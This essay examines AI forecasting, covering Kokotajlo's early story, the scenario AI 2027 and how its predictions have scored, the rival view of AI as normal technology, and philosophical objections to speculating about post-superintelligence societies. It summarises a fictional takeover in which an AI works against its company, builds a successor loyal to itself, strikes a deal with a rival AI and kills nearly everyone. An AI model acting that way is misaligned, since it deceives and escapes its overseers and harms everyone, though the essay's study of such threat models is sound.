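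He had several reasons for doing this. Serious discussions of AI's future mostly concern abstractions such as growth rates, and trying to write a concrete example can show you that something is more or less plausible than you thought. Most storytellers also choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events happen in order and aren't arranged to make a point. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had also asked for a story giving world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion, because he couldn't write a plausible one himself unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast.

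In Kokotajlo's story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun to talk to but not very useful. In 2023, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training far bigger models. In 2024, they refine those models instead of building bigger ones, and the hype fades. In 2025, researchers build a large model into a bigger system and train it to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The same technique makes AI assistants useful in 2026, so the assistants depend on the Diplomacy work of 2025, which depends on the big models of 2023.

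He got a fair amount right. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out in the sequel, *AI 2027*, that he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs, models that reason in writing before answering, and people getting better answers by running models for longer. The same authors add that he got many things wrong. He had Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election, for example, and his account of 2026 includes nothing like the AI-written proofs of that year.

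Kokotajlo found the story hard to write. He kept asking what would really happen, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At many points he left in something that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

He had meant to continue until the story reached singularity, extinction or utopia. In a later note, he explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027 and the singularity follows by about 2029. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, so he first posted the years leading up to it and never finished the rest.

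The note also mentions readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away and still found the story about right. They hadn't noticed how soon after 2026 something drastic would happen in it. People can evidently agree about the next five years and still disagree completely about the year after that.

### Carrying on past superintelligence

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*. He and his co-authors wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people.

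The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses its AI to speed up AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply. By August its AI can do the same for all of the company's research, and by December it is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

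In October, somebody leaks a memo warning that the newest AI seems to be working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending, they vote 6–4 to continue. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to the company, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal with each other, robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer design, which works. Two changed votes would have reversed the decision, so in the story the outcome depends heavily on the institutions in place beforehand.

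*AI 2027* calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. Its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It becomes less certain after that, because AI speeds up AI research enough to change those trends, and it estimates that progress through 2027 might plausibly be about five times faster or slower than the scenario describes. It becomes less certain again when the scenario reaches October 2027, because it then has to guess the strategy of AIs more capable than people, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

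This is Vingean uncertainty, and the usual response is to predict who wins without specifying how. Eli Lifland and his coauthors specified how anyway, because they thought much of the project's value would be lost if they wrote only that the AI finds some way to win. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that once misaligned AIs run everything, the bad outcome is overdetermined, and that the biological weapon is just the mechanism they picked. So a reader could doubt that the AIs would use a biological weapon and still accept the forecast of a bad outcome.

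Even the date in the title of AI 2027 is a weaker forecast than it looks. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Lifland said that the schedule roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was later, but the story was so detailed that moving it by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work.

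### Multiplying the years

Let *A*₁ be the claim that the account of the first year is broadly right, *A*₂ the same claim about the second year, and so on. The probability that the whole story is broadly right for *n* years is

$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times\dots\times P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

Suppose each year of a forecast has a 0.8 chance of being broadly right if all the earlier years were. The chance that the whole forecast is broadly right is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, over five years and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, over ten. The years don't have to be independent, because each 0.8 is already conditional on the earlier years being right. For a ten-year forecast to have an even chance of being broadly right, each year would need a chance of about 0.93.

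Choosing the likeliest event at every step doesn't solve the problem and can make the story less realistic. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the likelier option each month will never include the event, and the result is the likeliest single story. But five years would contain 1.8 such events on average, and if the months are independent, the chance of having none is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably contained too few very strange events.

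The break-in at Hugging Face may be one such event, since no AI in the story does anything like it in 2026.

A story that is improbable as a whole may still contain probable parts. If a five-year story has a 0.33 chance of being right, and some feature of its last year has a 0.5 chance of appearing even if the story is wrong, the chance of that feature is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about two in three. In Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, AI that played Diplomacy was an important step towards useful assistants. AI mastered the game sooner than he expected, but the method was less useful for other purposes than he had predicted, and useful assistants arrived without that step.

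Writers can also learn from failing to make a story work. Lifland recalled that the authors spent some time trying to write a good ending in which solving alignment took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find international politics that allowed the delay and seemed realistic. The failed attempts showed them which assumption they would need and how hard it was to justify, though failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it won't happen. By July 2026 the team had written a story with a much longer delay, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The team presents the story as what should happen, so it doesn't show that they now consider such a deal likely.

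A detailed story is also easier to criticize. Someone who thinks *AI 2027* goes wrong can point to the month where it does, whereas an error in a general argument about AI risk is harder to locate. Readers can also check the story's dates and numbers against events.

### How the first years have scored

The most detailed early check came from the authors themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. These were some of the results:

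| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, progress on the numerical measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, though that figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly kept to schedule. The 65% comes from averaging within each category first, which keeps computing power from making up nearly half of the result and gives a range of 58–66%. Averaging the predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. There is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, because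 the main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce. But the result is probably best treated as somewhere between 58% and 84%.

One measure was ambiguous because the authors had made a mistake in a graph. The graph showed the length of programming tasks that AI could handle, measured by how long they take a person. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as on a curve their model had actually produced.

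The speed-up of AI research, which the story's whole intelligence explosion depends on, scored far worse, at about 17% of the predicted pace. The score is low mostly because the story overestimated how much AI was already helping at the start. AI Futures Project explains that when the authors published the story, they hadn't seen a METR study in which programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. They later decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had thought, and that only by late 2025 had it reached the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. AI did become more helpful during 2025, but almost none of that progress shows up when it is measured from the original starting point.

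The authors then used the overall pace to revise their forecast. In the story, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put the jump between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

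Dividing by 0.65 assumes that events will happen in the same order, only later. This is risky because several outcomes in the story depend on the order. If AI learns to do research before China makes a serious effort to catch up, the race that pushes the committee towards its decision may be much less intense.

Outside checks gave mixed results too. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from October 2025, looked at a test of how well AI can use a computer. The best model was a month late and three percentage points short of the forecast, though on a revised version of the test. In 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from the story listed 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 14 of those were confirmed. Another 4 were behind, 13 were only starting to show signs of coming true, and 9 couldn't be tested yet. The tracker's owner noticed that predictions about security and government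 were doing better than those about what AI could do.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found the same kind of resemblance. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been the most cautious contributor to the original timeline. Its April review points out that in the story an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and OpenBrain later keeps a dangerous model from the public. In reality, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic limited access to the model to about forty organisations.

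Other parallels are looser. In the story, the government's security rules lead OpenBrain to sideline employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon declared a whole company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after it refused certain terms, and a judge blocked the order. FutureSearch treats this as a parallel, but a reader looking for resemblances between a long story and a year of news will find some. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details of a story were right or how close they came.

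The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had seen the length of tasks AI could handle grow faster and programming agents become much more useful. FutureSearch moved its median from 2032 to 2031. These people were watching the same evidence closely, and within a year or so they revised their dates by more time than the story's jump to superintelligence takes.

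In its most recent grading, published on 16 August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. The rise from 65% is partly due to dropping old predictions, including the programming test from mid-2025, on which actual progress had fallen well behind the story. The project calculated that at 75% of the story's pace, programming would be automated in mid-2027.

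AI 2027 also had some clear misses, by its authors' own account. The biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a particular survey, though the authors suspected that the survey was a poor measure. In the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges its companies' AI research into one national effort, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. Their estimate of China's technical lag was nearly right: they predicted six months, and it turned out to be about seven. Like the older forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, AI 2027 predicted the technology better than it predicted how a government would respond.

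The other change they made in August was to start forecasting when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as was technically feasible. These forecasts are conditional, so anyone who wants an unconditional date also has to judge whether governments will allow development to go that fast.

### The part nobody has tested

All these gradings cover the story up to the middle of 2026. Nobody has tested the automated programmer of March 2027, the rapid advance to superintelligence, the committee's vote or either ending. The authors wrote the tested part mostly by extending trends, and they considered it much better grounded than the rest.

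If the early years of a forecast turn out broadly right, the whole story becomes more likely, but only because those years are no longer in doubt. When each year of a five-year story has a 0.8 chance of being right, two good years raise the chance of the whole from 0.8⁵ (0.33) to 0.8³ (0.51). The chances for the last three years don't change unless you conclude that the authors are better forecasters than you had thought. That conclusion is reasonable for their forecasts of test scores and revenue, but much less so for their forecast of a superintelligence's strategy, which they had to guess in a different way. If each of the last three years has only a 0.5 chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.13 even after two good years.

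### The same next few years, and then a different world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In their forecast, businesses hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems and reorganise their work, and people do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next fifty years. Plenty of work remains in controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

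In *AI 2027*, a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year. If it kept doubling every year for five years, it would grow to 32 times its original size, while an economy growing at a normal 3% a year would grow by 16%.

In November 2025, both groups of authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which explains where they disagree. They mainly disagree about what comes before strong AGI, which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* authors think a company could build it largely by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory because it would have to learn from use in the real world, where companies, customers and regulators would limit how fast it could improve as well as how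 fast it spread.

So the two groups disagree about more than timing. Narayanan and Kapoor think that by the time anyone had strong AGI, society would have spent years adapting to earlier AI, and the AGI would enter a very different world from the one in *AI 2027*. They consider that endpoint beyond what people can reasonably foresee and plan for, so they don't forecast that stage.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, starting with the claim that adoption will be slow. Programming tools have been adopted quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code went from over $500 million in annualised revenue in September 2025 to over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, according to figures cited by the AI Futures Project. This is evidence against the idea that businesses will always be slow to adopt AI, but programmers can often test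 the code they get and don't need a permit to use it. Hospitals and power stations are harder cases for the AI Futures Project, and a programming tool's revenue is weak evidence of how quickly they will adopt AI.

The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of the authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and would matter at least as much as the internet. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at tasks like booking a flight in 2029. They also agreed that AI alignment was unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

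Both groups also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. At least in mathematics, both were wrong. By November 2026, more than two years before that date, AI had proved that VP differs from VNP.

Because the forecasts overlap in the early years, grading those years does little to settle the larger argument. If one group gives an event a 90% chance and the other gives it 85%, someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right should be only about 51% confident in the first group after the event happens. Both groups would probably have given similar chances to most of the 2025 predictions, so a respectable grade for *AI 2027* is only weak evidence that its later chapters are more accurate than the slow future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

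Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in the statement that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. They doubt that even this would lead to superintelligence, because they expect the obstacles outside the laboratory to remain. The two forecasting teams said they were working together on measures that could show in advance which future was coming.

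## The case against speculating, and the replies

Some philosophers think that trying to describe the world after superintelligence does harm, though people who disagree about what that world will be like usually agree that the attempt is worthwhile. Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) is the best-known case against such speculation. It is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, where ethicists were debating immortality and mind-reading machines, but it also criticises a forecast about AI.

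He complained that writers on future technology turn possibilities into near certainties, use up ethical attention that existing problems need, and ask questions that can't be made intelligible. The last complaint matters most here because it concerns how anyone could judge a society that doesn't exist yet.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann describes a common kind of argument that starts with a technology somebody might develop and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now. Partway through, the possibility is treated as inevitable, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

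His clearest example is about ageing. He thinks it legitimate to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, which leaves out how likely the research is to succeed, anyone who doubts that it will bring immortality any time soon is already complicit in murder.

This mistakes a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that mind-reading machines would end privacy if they existed, and a 2% chance that anyone will build them within thirty years. The chance that they end privacy by then is 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. An ethicist who takes the machines for granted will discuss the problem as if the chance were 90%.

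Nordmann found several ways writers drop the "if" from their forecasts. A Guardian article predicted that within thirty years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. It assured readers that this was the most conservative of a range of scenarios, and so not far-fetched. Other writers assume that engineers can build anything the laws of nature allow. Others reverse the burden of proof by making doubters justify not preparing for a technology that nobody has shown is coming.

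He contrasts this with global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands might be under water within decades, they asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, instead of starting an ethical debate about life under water.

Vinge noticed a similar danger in 1998. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and almost inevitable, and Vinge badly wanted to agree. But he pointed out that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not the claims were true, and that his own enthusiasm was a reason to be careful.

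A defender of speculation can accept all of this and keep the claims conditional. Armin Grunwald, who works on the ethics of technology, takes roughly this position. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't present the results as applied ethics. He would call it explorative philosophy, which includes asking what our visions of the future mean and what they imply about human beings. Someone could then describe a society of brain emulations in as much detail as Hanson did without asserting that it will exist.

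This answers the complaint about lost conditions. But many people speculate about superintelligence to decide what to do now, and Grunwald's division seems to rule out that use. The division works best when decisions can wait until the technology is close enough to study. If preparing takes longer than the warning time, somebody has to act on the speculation or not prepare at all.

Another reply is to judge how plausible each expectation is. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, called for "reality checks" and more discussion of the quality of promises. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody can check a statement about the future against reality. They proposed separating three claims that a promise usually contains: that the technology will work, that people will use it as intended, and that it will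 do some good.

Lucivero and colleagues use the example of a chip that would count sperm so that men could test their fertility at home. The public announcement stressed reliability, privacy and lower costs. To judge whether the chip will work, they suggest visiting the laboratory, where researchers talk more openly about their difficulties than in a press release. The developers did not consider the chip accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests. To judge how people will use it, one can ask gynaecologists and patients. These groups may disagree about what makes the chip good, since a patient may want to avoid the doctor while the doctor wants to check the result.

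Part of this method carries over to superintelligence. Forecasters can judge whether a proposed route is feasible by talking to the people working on it and examining their prototypes. But they can't interview the users, who will live among institutions and habits that haven't formed yet, so the method is weakest where not knowing the starting point causes the most trouble.

A plausibility check also doesn't stop people from treating a future as settled. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, notes that they can do this with well-founded forecasts as well as wild ones. Someone who gives one future an 80% chance and then considers only that future has forgotten that it might not happen, as has someone who takes mind-reading machines for granted.

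### Attention as a scarce resource

Nordmann regards ethical concern as scarce, so his complaint about attention would apply even to writers who state their conditions carefully. When ethicists discuss machines that read thoughts, they have less time for deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using in 2007. Its electrodes can relieve tremors or severe depression at the flick of a switch, and can also alter a patient's mood. Nordmann and Rip added the example of remote patient monitoring, which they expected to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals. Ethicists of nanotechnology had paid it little attention.

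They also thought speculative ethics helped sell the technology. When philosophers debate the ethics of a predicted device, they make the prediction more credible, so the most visionary promoters are the first to ask for an ethical debate.

Some evidence suggests that attention goes to remote possibilities. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* (2025), a quantitative study of bioethics journals, found that the most prominent papers on enhancement dealt with speculative possibilities and that none of them dealt with existing technologies. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, describe a similar imbalance in the debate about stem cells, where arguments over the moral status of embryos left questions such as informed consent and the exploitation of women largely neglected. That debate wasn't speculative, but it suggests that attention is limited. Neither case shows that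 the same philosophers would otherwise have written about the neglected subjects.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that the issue of speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists should concentrate on whatever best promotes what is valuable, even if it is neither current nor likely. Cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if that outcome is bad enough. She also thought that excluding scenarios judged too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

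Nordmann and Rip answered that arguments like this overlook the opportunity cost, meaning the good that the same effort could have done elsewhere. But opportunity costs belong in Roache's calculation too, so the two sides disagree mostly about the numbers. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* its size, and *e* the fraction of it that a research project would prevent. The expected benefit of the project is then

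$$p \times L \times e$$

Suppose a present problem is certain to harm 1,000 people, and a project would prevent 1% of that harm, sparing 10 people. A remote disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would harm a billion people. A project that would prevent a millionth of that harm spares one person in expectation, so it is a worse use of time than working on the present problem. A project that would prevent a ten-thousandth spares 100 people in expectation, so it is a much better use. The disaster's size and probability are the same in both cases, so the comparison depends on how much of the harm the project would prevent.

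So the comparison can depend on *e*, which measures how much early thinking helps. The unpredictability of the later world matters to Roache's argument because it can lower *e*. Someone who works on a problem decades before it arises, without knowing the technology or institutions involved, may produce advice that nobody can use. In that case *e* is zero, and even a very large *L* doesn't make up for it.

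The probability *p* is also a problem. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2020) criticises arguments that draw a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will lead to something very good or very bad. Such arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to a weapons factory jokingly puts a new pistol to his head, it is enough to tell him that it may be loaded. But almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster or triumph. A new medical treatment might have lethal side effects, and a new device might help terrorists.

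Hansson quotes a passage about the very slim chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth. Someone could just as easily suggest that its discoveries might one day save the Earth. Anyone who counts only one of these possibilities will get a lopsided answer, and Hansson thinks this is especially likely when one side of a debate is better organised than the other.

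Scientists can sometimes rule out such a story. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth into polywater and end life. The idea was chemically implausible, and researchers soon showed that the substance didn't exist. No known law rules out superintelligence, so it can't be dismissed in this way, and the argument about *p* has to rely on other evidence.

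King and colleagues give an example of early ethics work that was useful even though the forecast behind it was wrong about the timing. In 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010 who would take a battery of genetic tests and then receive drugs matched to the results. Medicine had not reached that level by 2010. But the Human Genome Project had spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and insurers might use genetic information. According to King and colleagues, this work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws.

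This supports Roache's point about guidance, but it is a fairly easy case because employers, insurers and genetic tests all existed in 1999. The ethicists were imagining more of something familiar, so *e* was probably much higher than it would be for work on a society of emulated brains.

Nordmann's own test for a reasonable extrapolation is whether it underwrites research that somebody is funding now. Superintelligence would have had trouble passing this test in 2007, but it does much better today, when researchers at Google DeepMind write long reports on how to get there from human-level AI. Nordmann would still want ethicists to ask what pursuing superintelligence requires of people now, and to leave aside the world it might produce.

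### Judging a society that doesn't exist yet

Nordmann's complaint about intelligibility would stand even if forecasts were accurate and attention were unlimited. He distinguishes between asking what the future will bring and asking why we should now accept some particular promise about it. He thinks that only people who ask the latter have a standpoint from which to judge. His reasoning can be set out in steps:

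1. To call a future society better or worse than ours, we need a standard.
2. People get their standards from a particular historical situation, including its needs, its laws and its idea of what a person is.
3. The imagined technology would do away with that situation, and perhaps with the kind of people who live in it.
4. Our present standards therefore have no obvious authority over the future society, and we don't know what its own standards will be.
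5. Every other way of judging it from here also fails.

Nordmann considers four ways of judging the future. We could measure it against an unchanging human nature, but history gives little reason to believe in one. We could measure it against present conditions, but we are asking about a future in which those conditions have ended. We could tell future people what is good for them, but that is paternalism. Or we could refuse to judge and trust that whatever happens will result from more or less sensible choices, but then we have given up on ethics. He allows that the list may be incomplete.

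Nordmann adds that we can't form a clear idea of an improved humanity. It is easy to wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, because people already know what it is to practise and get better. It is much harder to say whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting one another. People who try to describe an enhanced human usually treat the person as a machine with separate settings and turn each one up, so that strong becomes stronger and happy becomes happier.

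Nordmann's difficulty differs from the one Popper raised about predicting discoveries. Suppose a traveller returned from the year 2200 with a complete and accurate description of it. That would solve all the forecasting problems, but if Nordmann is right, we still couldn't say whether the news was good.

Lucivero and colleagues provide some support for his premises by arguing that technology regularly changes morality. One of their examples is the contraceptive pill. By separating sex from procreation, it weakened one of the main grounds on which people had condemned homosexuality. Someone who judged a forecast of the pill by the morals of 1950 might have reached a verdict that many people who grew up with the pill would reject. They conclude that forecasts about technology are often too bold, while the moral judgements that go with them are too conservative. Their remedy is to study how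 morals changed in the past and use the patterns to imagine how they might change again, which means more speculation about values.

Roache gave no real answer to this part of the critique. In a note, she wrote that the problem arguably didn't exist and that she had no space to explain why. She could have replied in several ways.

A forecaster can predict an outcome without judging it. Hanson could argue that the wages of emulated workers would fall to about the cost of their hardware without deciding whether that was good. Nordmann's argument doesn't apply to such a forecast, provided that its words still mean something in the world it describes. They may not, because, as Hansson notes in citing Quine and Wittgenstein, the rules for using a word come from familiar circumstances and may give no answer in very strange ones. For example, if a mind is destroyed and somebody restores it from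 yesterday's backup, it isn't clear whether anyone has died. A forecaster can avoid this problem only by sticking to physical quantities such as energy use.

The third step also holds for only some futures. If a superintelligence killed everyone now alive, its victims would be people with present-day standards, so we could call this a disaster without knowing the values of a later society. The argument is strongest against judgements about distant and very different societies, such as whether a galaxy of merged minds would be a good outcome.

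Refusing to judge may not be neutral either. Nordmann worries about imposing our values on people who will have their own. But if Bostrom was right that the first superintelligence would keep its builders' values and reshape the world to suit them, somebody's present values will be imposed anyway, and the builders will choose which ones if everyone else declines to judge.

Nordmann accepts that we may be called on to evaluate other cultures, the past and imagined futures, so long as we know that our values aren't shared there and may not be relevant. He regards our present situation as the only starting point available, so he rules out pretending to judge without a standpoint. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023) strongly defends speculative work, but it also says that authors should admit that they are speculating and consider which values they are taking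 for granted. When someone today says that a society of emulations would be terrible, we learn for certain only that it would be terrible by the standards of someone living today.

### Two forecasts Nordmann disbelieved

Two of the forecasts that Nordmann presented as bad reasoning are now old enough to look at again. One came from a workshop on connecting brains to computers. In 2002, paralysed patients with such a connection could transmit 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and in 2006 they could transmit 40, or about five letters a minute. According to the workshop's draft minutes, people might communicate this way at about the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

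In 2021, researchers reported that a paralysed man with implanted electrodes could write 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute by imagining handwriting movements. In 2023, two teams decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, with frequent errors. People normally talk at about 150 words a minute.

The 2020 date for normal speech does not follow even from the extrapolation's own figures, whether "a similar rate" means exponential or linear growth. A rise from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years is growth by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Normal speech is about 7,200 bits a minute, counting 8 bits to a letter, as Nordmann does, and six characters to a word including the space. Exponential growth from 40 would have reached that in seven years, by 2013. Linear growth, adding 9.5 bits a minute each year, would have reached only 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about four words.

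Nordmann also objected that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, since a thought has a meaning and may not be located in one person's brain at all. The later systems avoided this problem by detecting the brain's attempts to move a hand or the muscles of speech. He was right to distrust the date, but his philosophical objection applied to reading minds, which fast communication turned out not to need.

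The other forecast came from Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well be false, and that it was therefore important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom had inferred equal probability from a lack of certainty. He thought Bostrom was asking people to consider the consequences of "something that remains incredible" when they could have been looking for better information.

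Twenty of the fifty years have passed, with thirty left. Today's AI proves new theorems but can't yet do nearly every job, so whether it counts as human-level depends on the definition. But Bostrom's main claim was only that the possibility deserved consideration, and he was plainly right about that.

Nordmann also read Bostrom uncharitably. Bostrom said that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. This means that both assumptions are bad, which doesn't imply that the two outcomes are equally likely.

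One failure and one success don't refute Nordmann's complaint about missing conditions, because the complaint is about reasoning, and a bad inference can have a true conclusion. If the only reason to consider AI had been that nobody could prove it impossible, the same reason would have applied to polywater.

Nordmann's complaint about attention is more open to objection. To save attention for credible futures, people have to recognise the incredible ones in advance. Nordmann counted human-level AI among the incredible ones nineteen years before AI was doing original mathematics. This was a serious mistake, because anyone who followed his judgement would have ignored one of the most important technologies of the period. However, two examples that he chose himself are far too few to show how often this kind of sorting goes wrong.

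### The 1998 objections to silence

Vinge's critics had already explained what is wrong with declining to speculate. Broderick and Hanson both quoted Anders Sandberg's complaint that many discussions of the singularity ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after it. Sandberg compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God." He thought it also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the change as all-powerful and inevitable.

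Sandberg and Nordmann both worried that people would come to see a future as inevitable. Nordmann thought this happens when people talk about it too confidently, and Sandberg thought it happens when they stop talking about it. Both could be right, since a person can be sure that the singularity is coming and still refuse to think about what it will be like.

Hanson reported that some of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people for trying to analyse the world after superintelligence, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers. Vinge replied that he still suspected that superhumans would be unknowable but liked to speculate about them anyway. He wrote that it was fun and that, if the takeoff was soft, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so".

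He didn't explain why he limited this to a soft takeoff. Presumably a gradual transition would give people time to use what they had worked out. But there is a case for extending it to an abrupt one, because people would then have no time to work out anything they hadn't considered beforehand.

Bostrom objected that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way, because we couldn't anticipate what our present actions would lead to. If the chance of a good outcome is the same whatever we do, or if we can't say how our actions would change it, then concern for the outcome gives us no reason to prefer one action to another.

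This shows how much someone gives up by claiming total ignorance, but it doesn't prove that the later world is predictable, since a belief can be discouraging and true. A person who says that nothing can be known about the world after superintelligence, and also says that a particular safety rule would make it better, contradicts himself. Steering toward a better outcome doesn't require much foresight either. If a rule would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, that is a reason to adopt it, unless its drawbacks outweigh the gain.

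### What a thought experiment can show

Nordmann did not object to imaginary cases as such. Descartes imagined a demon that deceives us about everything we perceive, and philosophers have learned from the idea without believing the demon exists. Nordmann thought stories about enhanced humans could be useful in the same way, for example by making us ask whether we would choose our own bodies and minds if we were free to. Urueña quotes a later essay in which Nordmann wrote that we can judge imagined worlds without paternalism if they don't have to serve as possible futures.

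A thought experiment can show that one thing follows from another. Hanson's emulated lawyer, for example, shows how low wages follow from cheap copying and a few other conditions. A reader can check each step without knowing whether anyone will ever emulate a brain. Even if a step fails, the exercise is useful because it reveals an assumption that needs defending.

An imagined case can also refute a general claim. Bostrom's superintelligence devoted to park benches, if it is possible, is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind must pursue worthy goals. Hansson warns that a case can test a theory only if the theory is meant to cover cases of that kind. A duplicated mind can't refute an account of personal identity meant only for creatures like us, just as the flight patterns of butterflies can't refute a theory about birds. Similarly, an economic theory built for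 human workers may not cover the copied workers that superintelligence could bring, so somebody has to argue that it still applies.

A thought experiment cannot show how likely its starting assumptions are. Suppose one proves that outcome *O* is certain on route *r*. Then *P*(*O* | *r*) is 1, so *P*(*O*) is at least *P*(*r*). This result is important if *r* has a probability of 60% and hardly matters if the probability is one in a million, but the proof is equally good in both cases.

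The evidence for *P*(*r*) has to come from observation, though a thought experiment can suggest what to observe. In 1998 Vinge imagined looking back from 2050 on a world in which the singularity never happened. In his scenario, software was the limit. Its effectiveness had grown only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold improvement in computers brought the same small gain. He then asked how people in the 1990s could have told which way things were going. If programmers went on designing systems step by step in a deterministic way, he would bet on the limit. If they began to get results from powerful hardware by non-deterministic methods resembling biology, he thought the singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in biological terms.

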